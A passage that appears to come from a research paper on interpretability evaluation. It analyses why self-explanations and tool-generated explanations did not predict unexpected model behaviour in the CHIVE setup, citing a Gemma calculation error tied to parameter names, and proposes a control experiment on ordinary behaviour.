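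CHIVE's baseline also includes the model's full response, which can show how it reached its conclusion. Gemma worked through randomNum correctly, step by step, before it misstated the range. A bare "yes" about heart disease reveals much less, so an explanation can add more. But a strong predictor cannot be the whole reason for CHIVE's negative result, because self-explanations did not help Gemma 3 12B either.

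CHIVE's tools failed partly because of the type of explanation they produced, which described the prompt and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. This accounts less well for why self-explanations failed, since they do name causes.

A likelier reason is that CHIVE selects unexpected behaviour. When a model judges a patient's risk of heart disease, the usual medical reasons may well be the real ones, and any capable model can state them. But nobody would expect the names of two parameters to change a calculation, so a reasonable-sounding explanation will miss the cause. CHIVE may therefore underestimate how useful self-explanations are for routine decisions, and tests on patient records may overestimate their usefulness for strange ones. Running CHIVE with the same models and predictors on behaviour that its screening step rates as ordinary would show how much of the disagreement comes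 from this selection.
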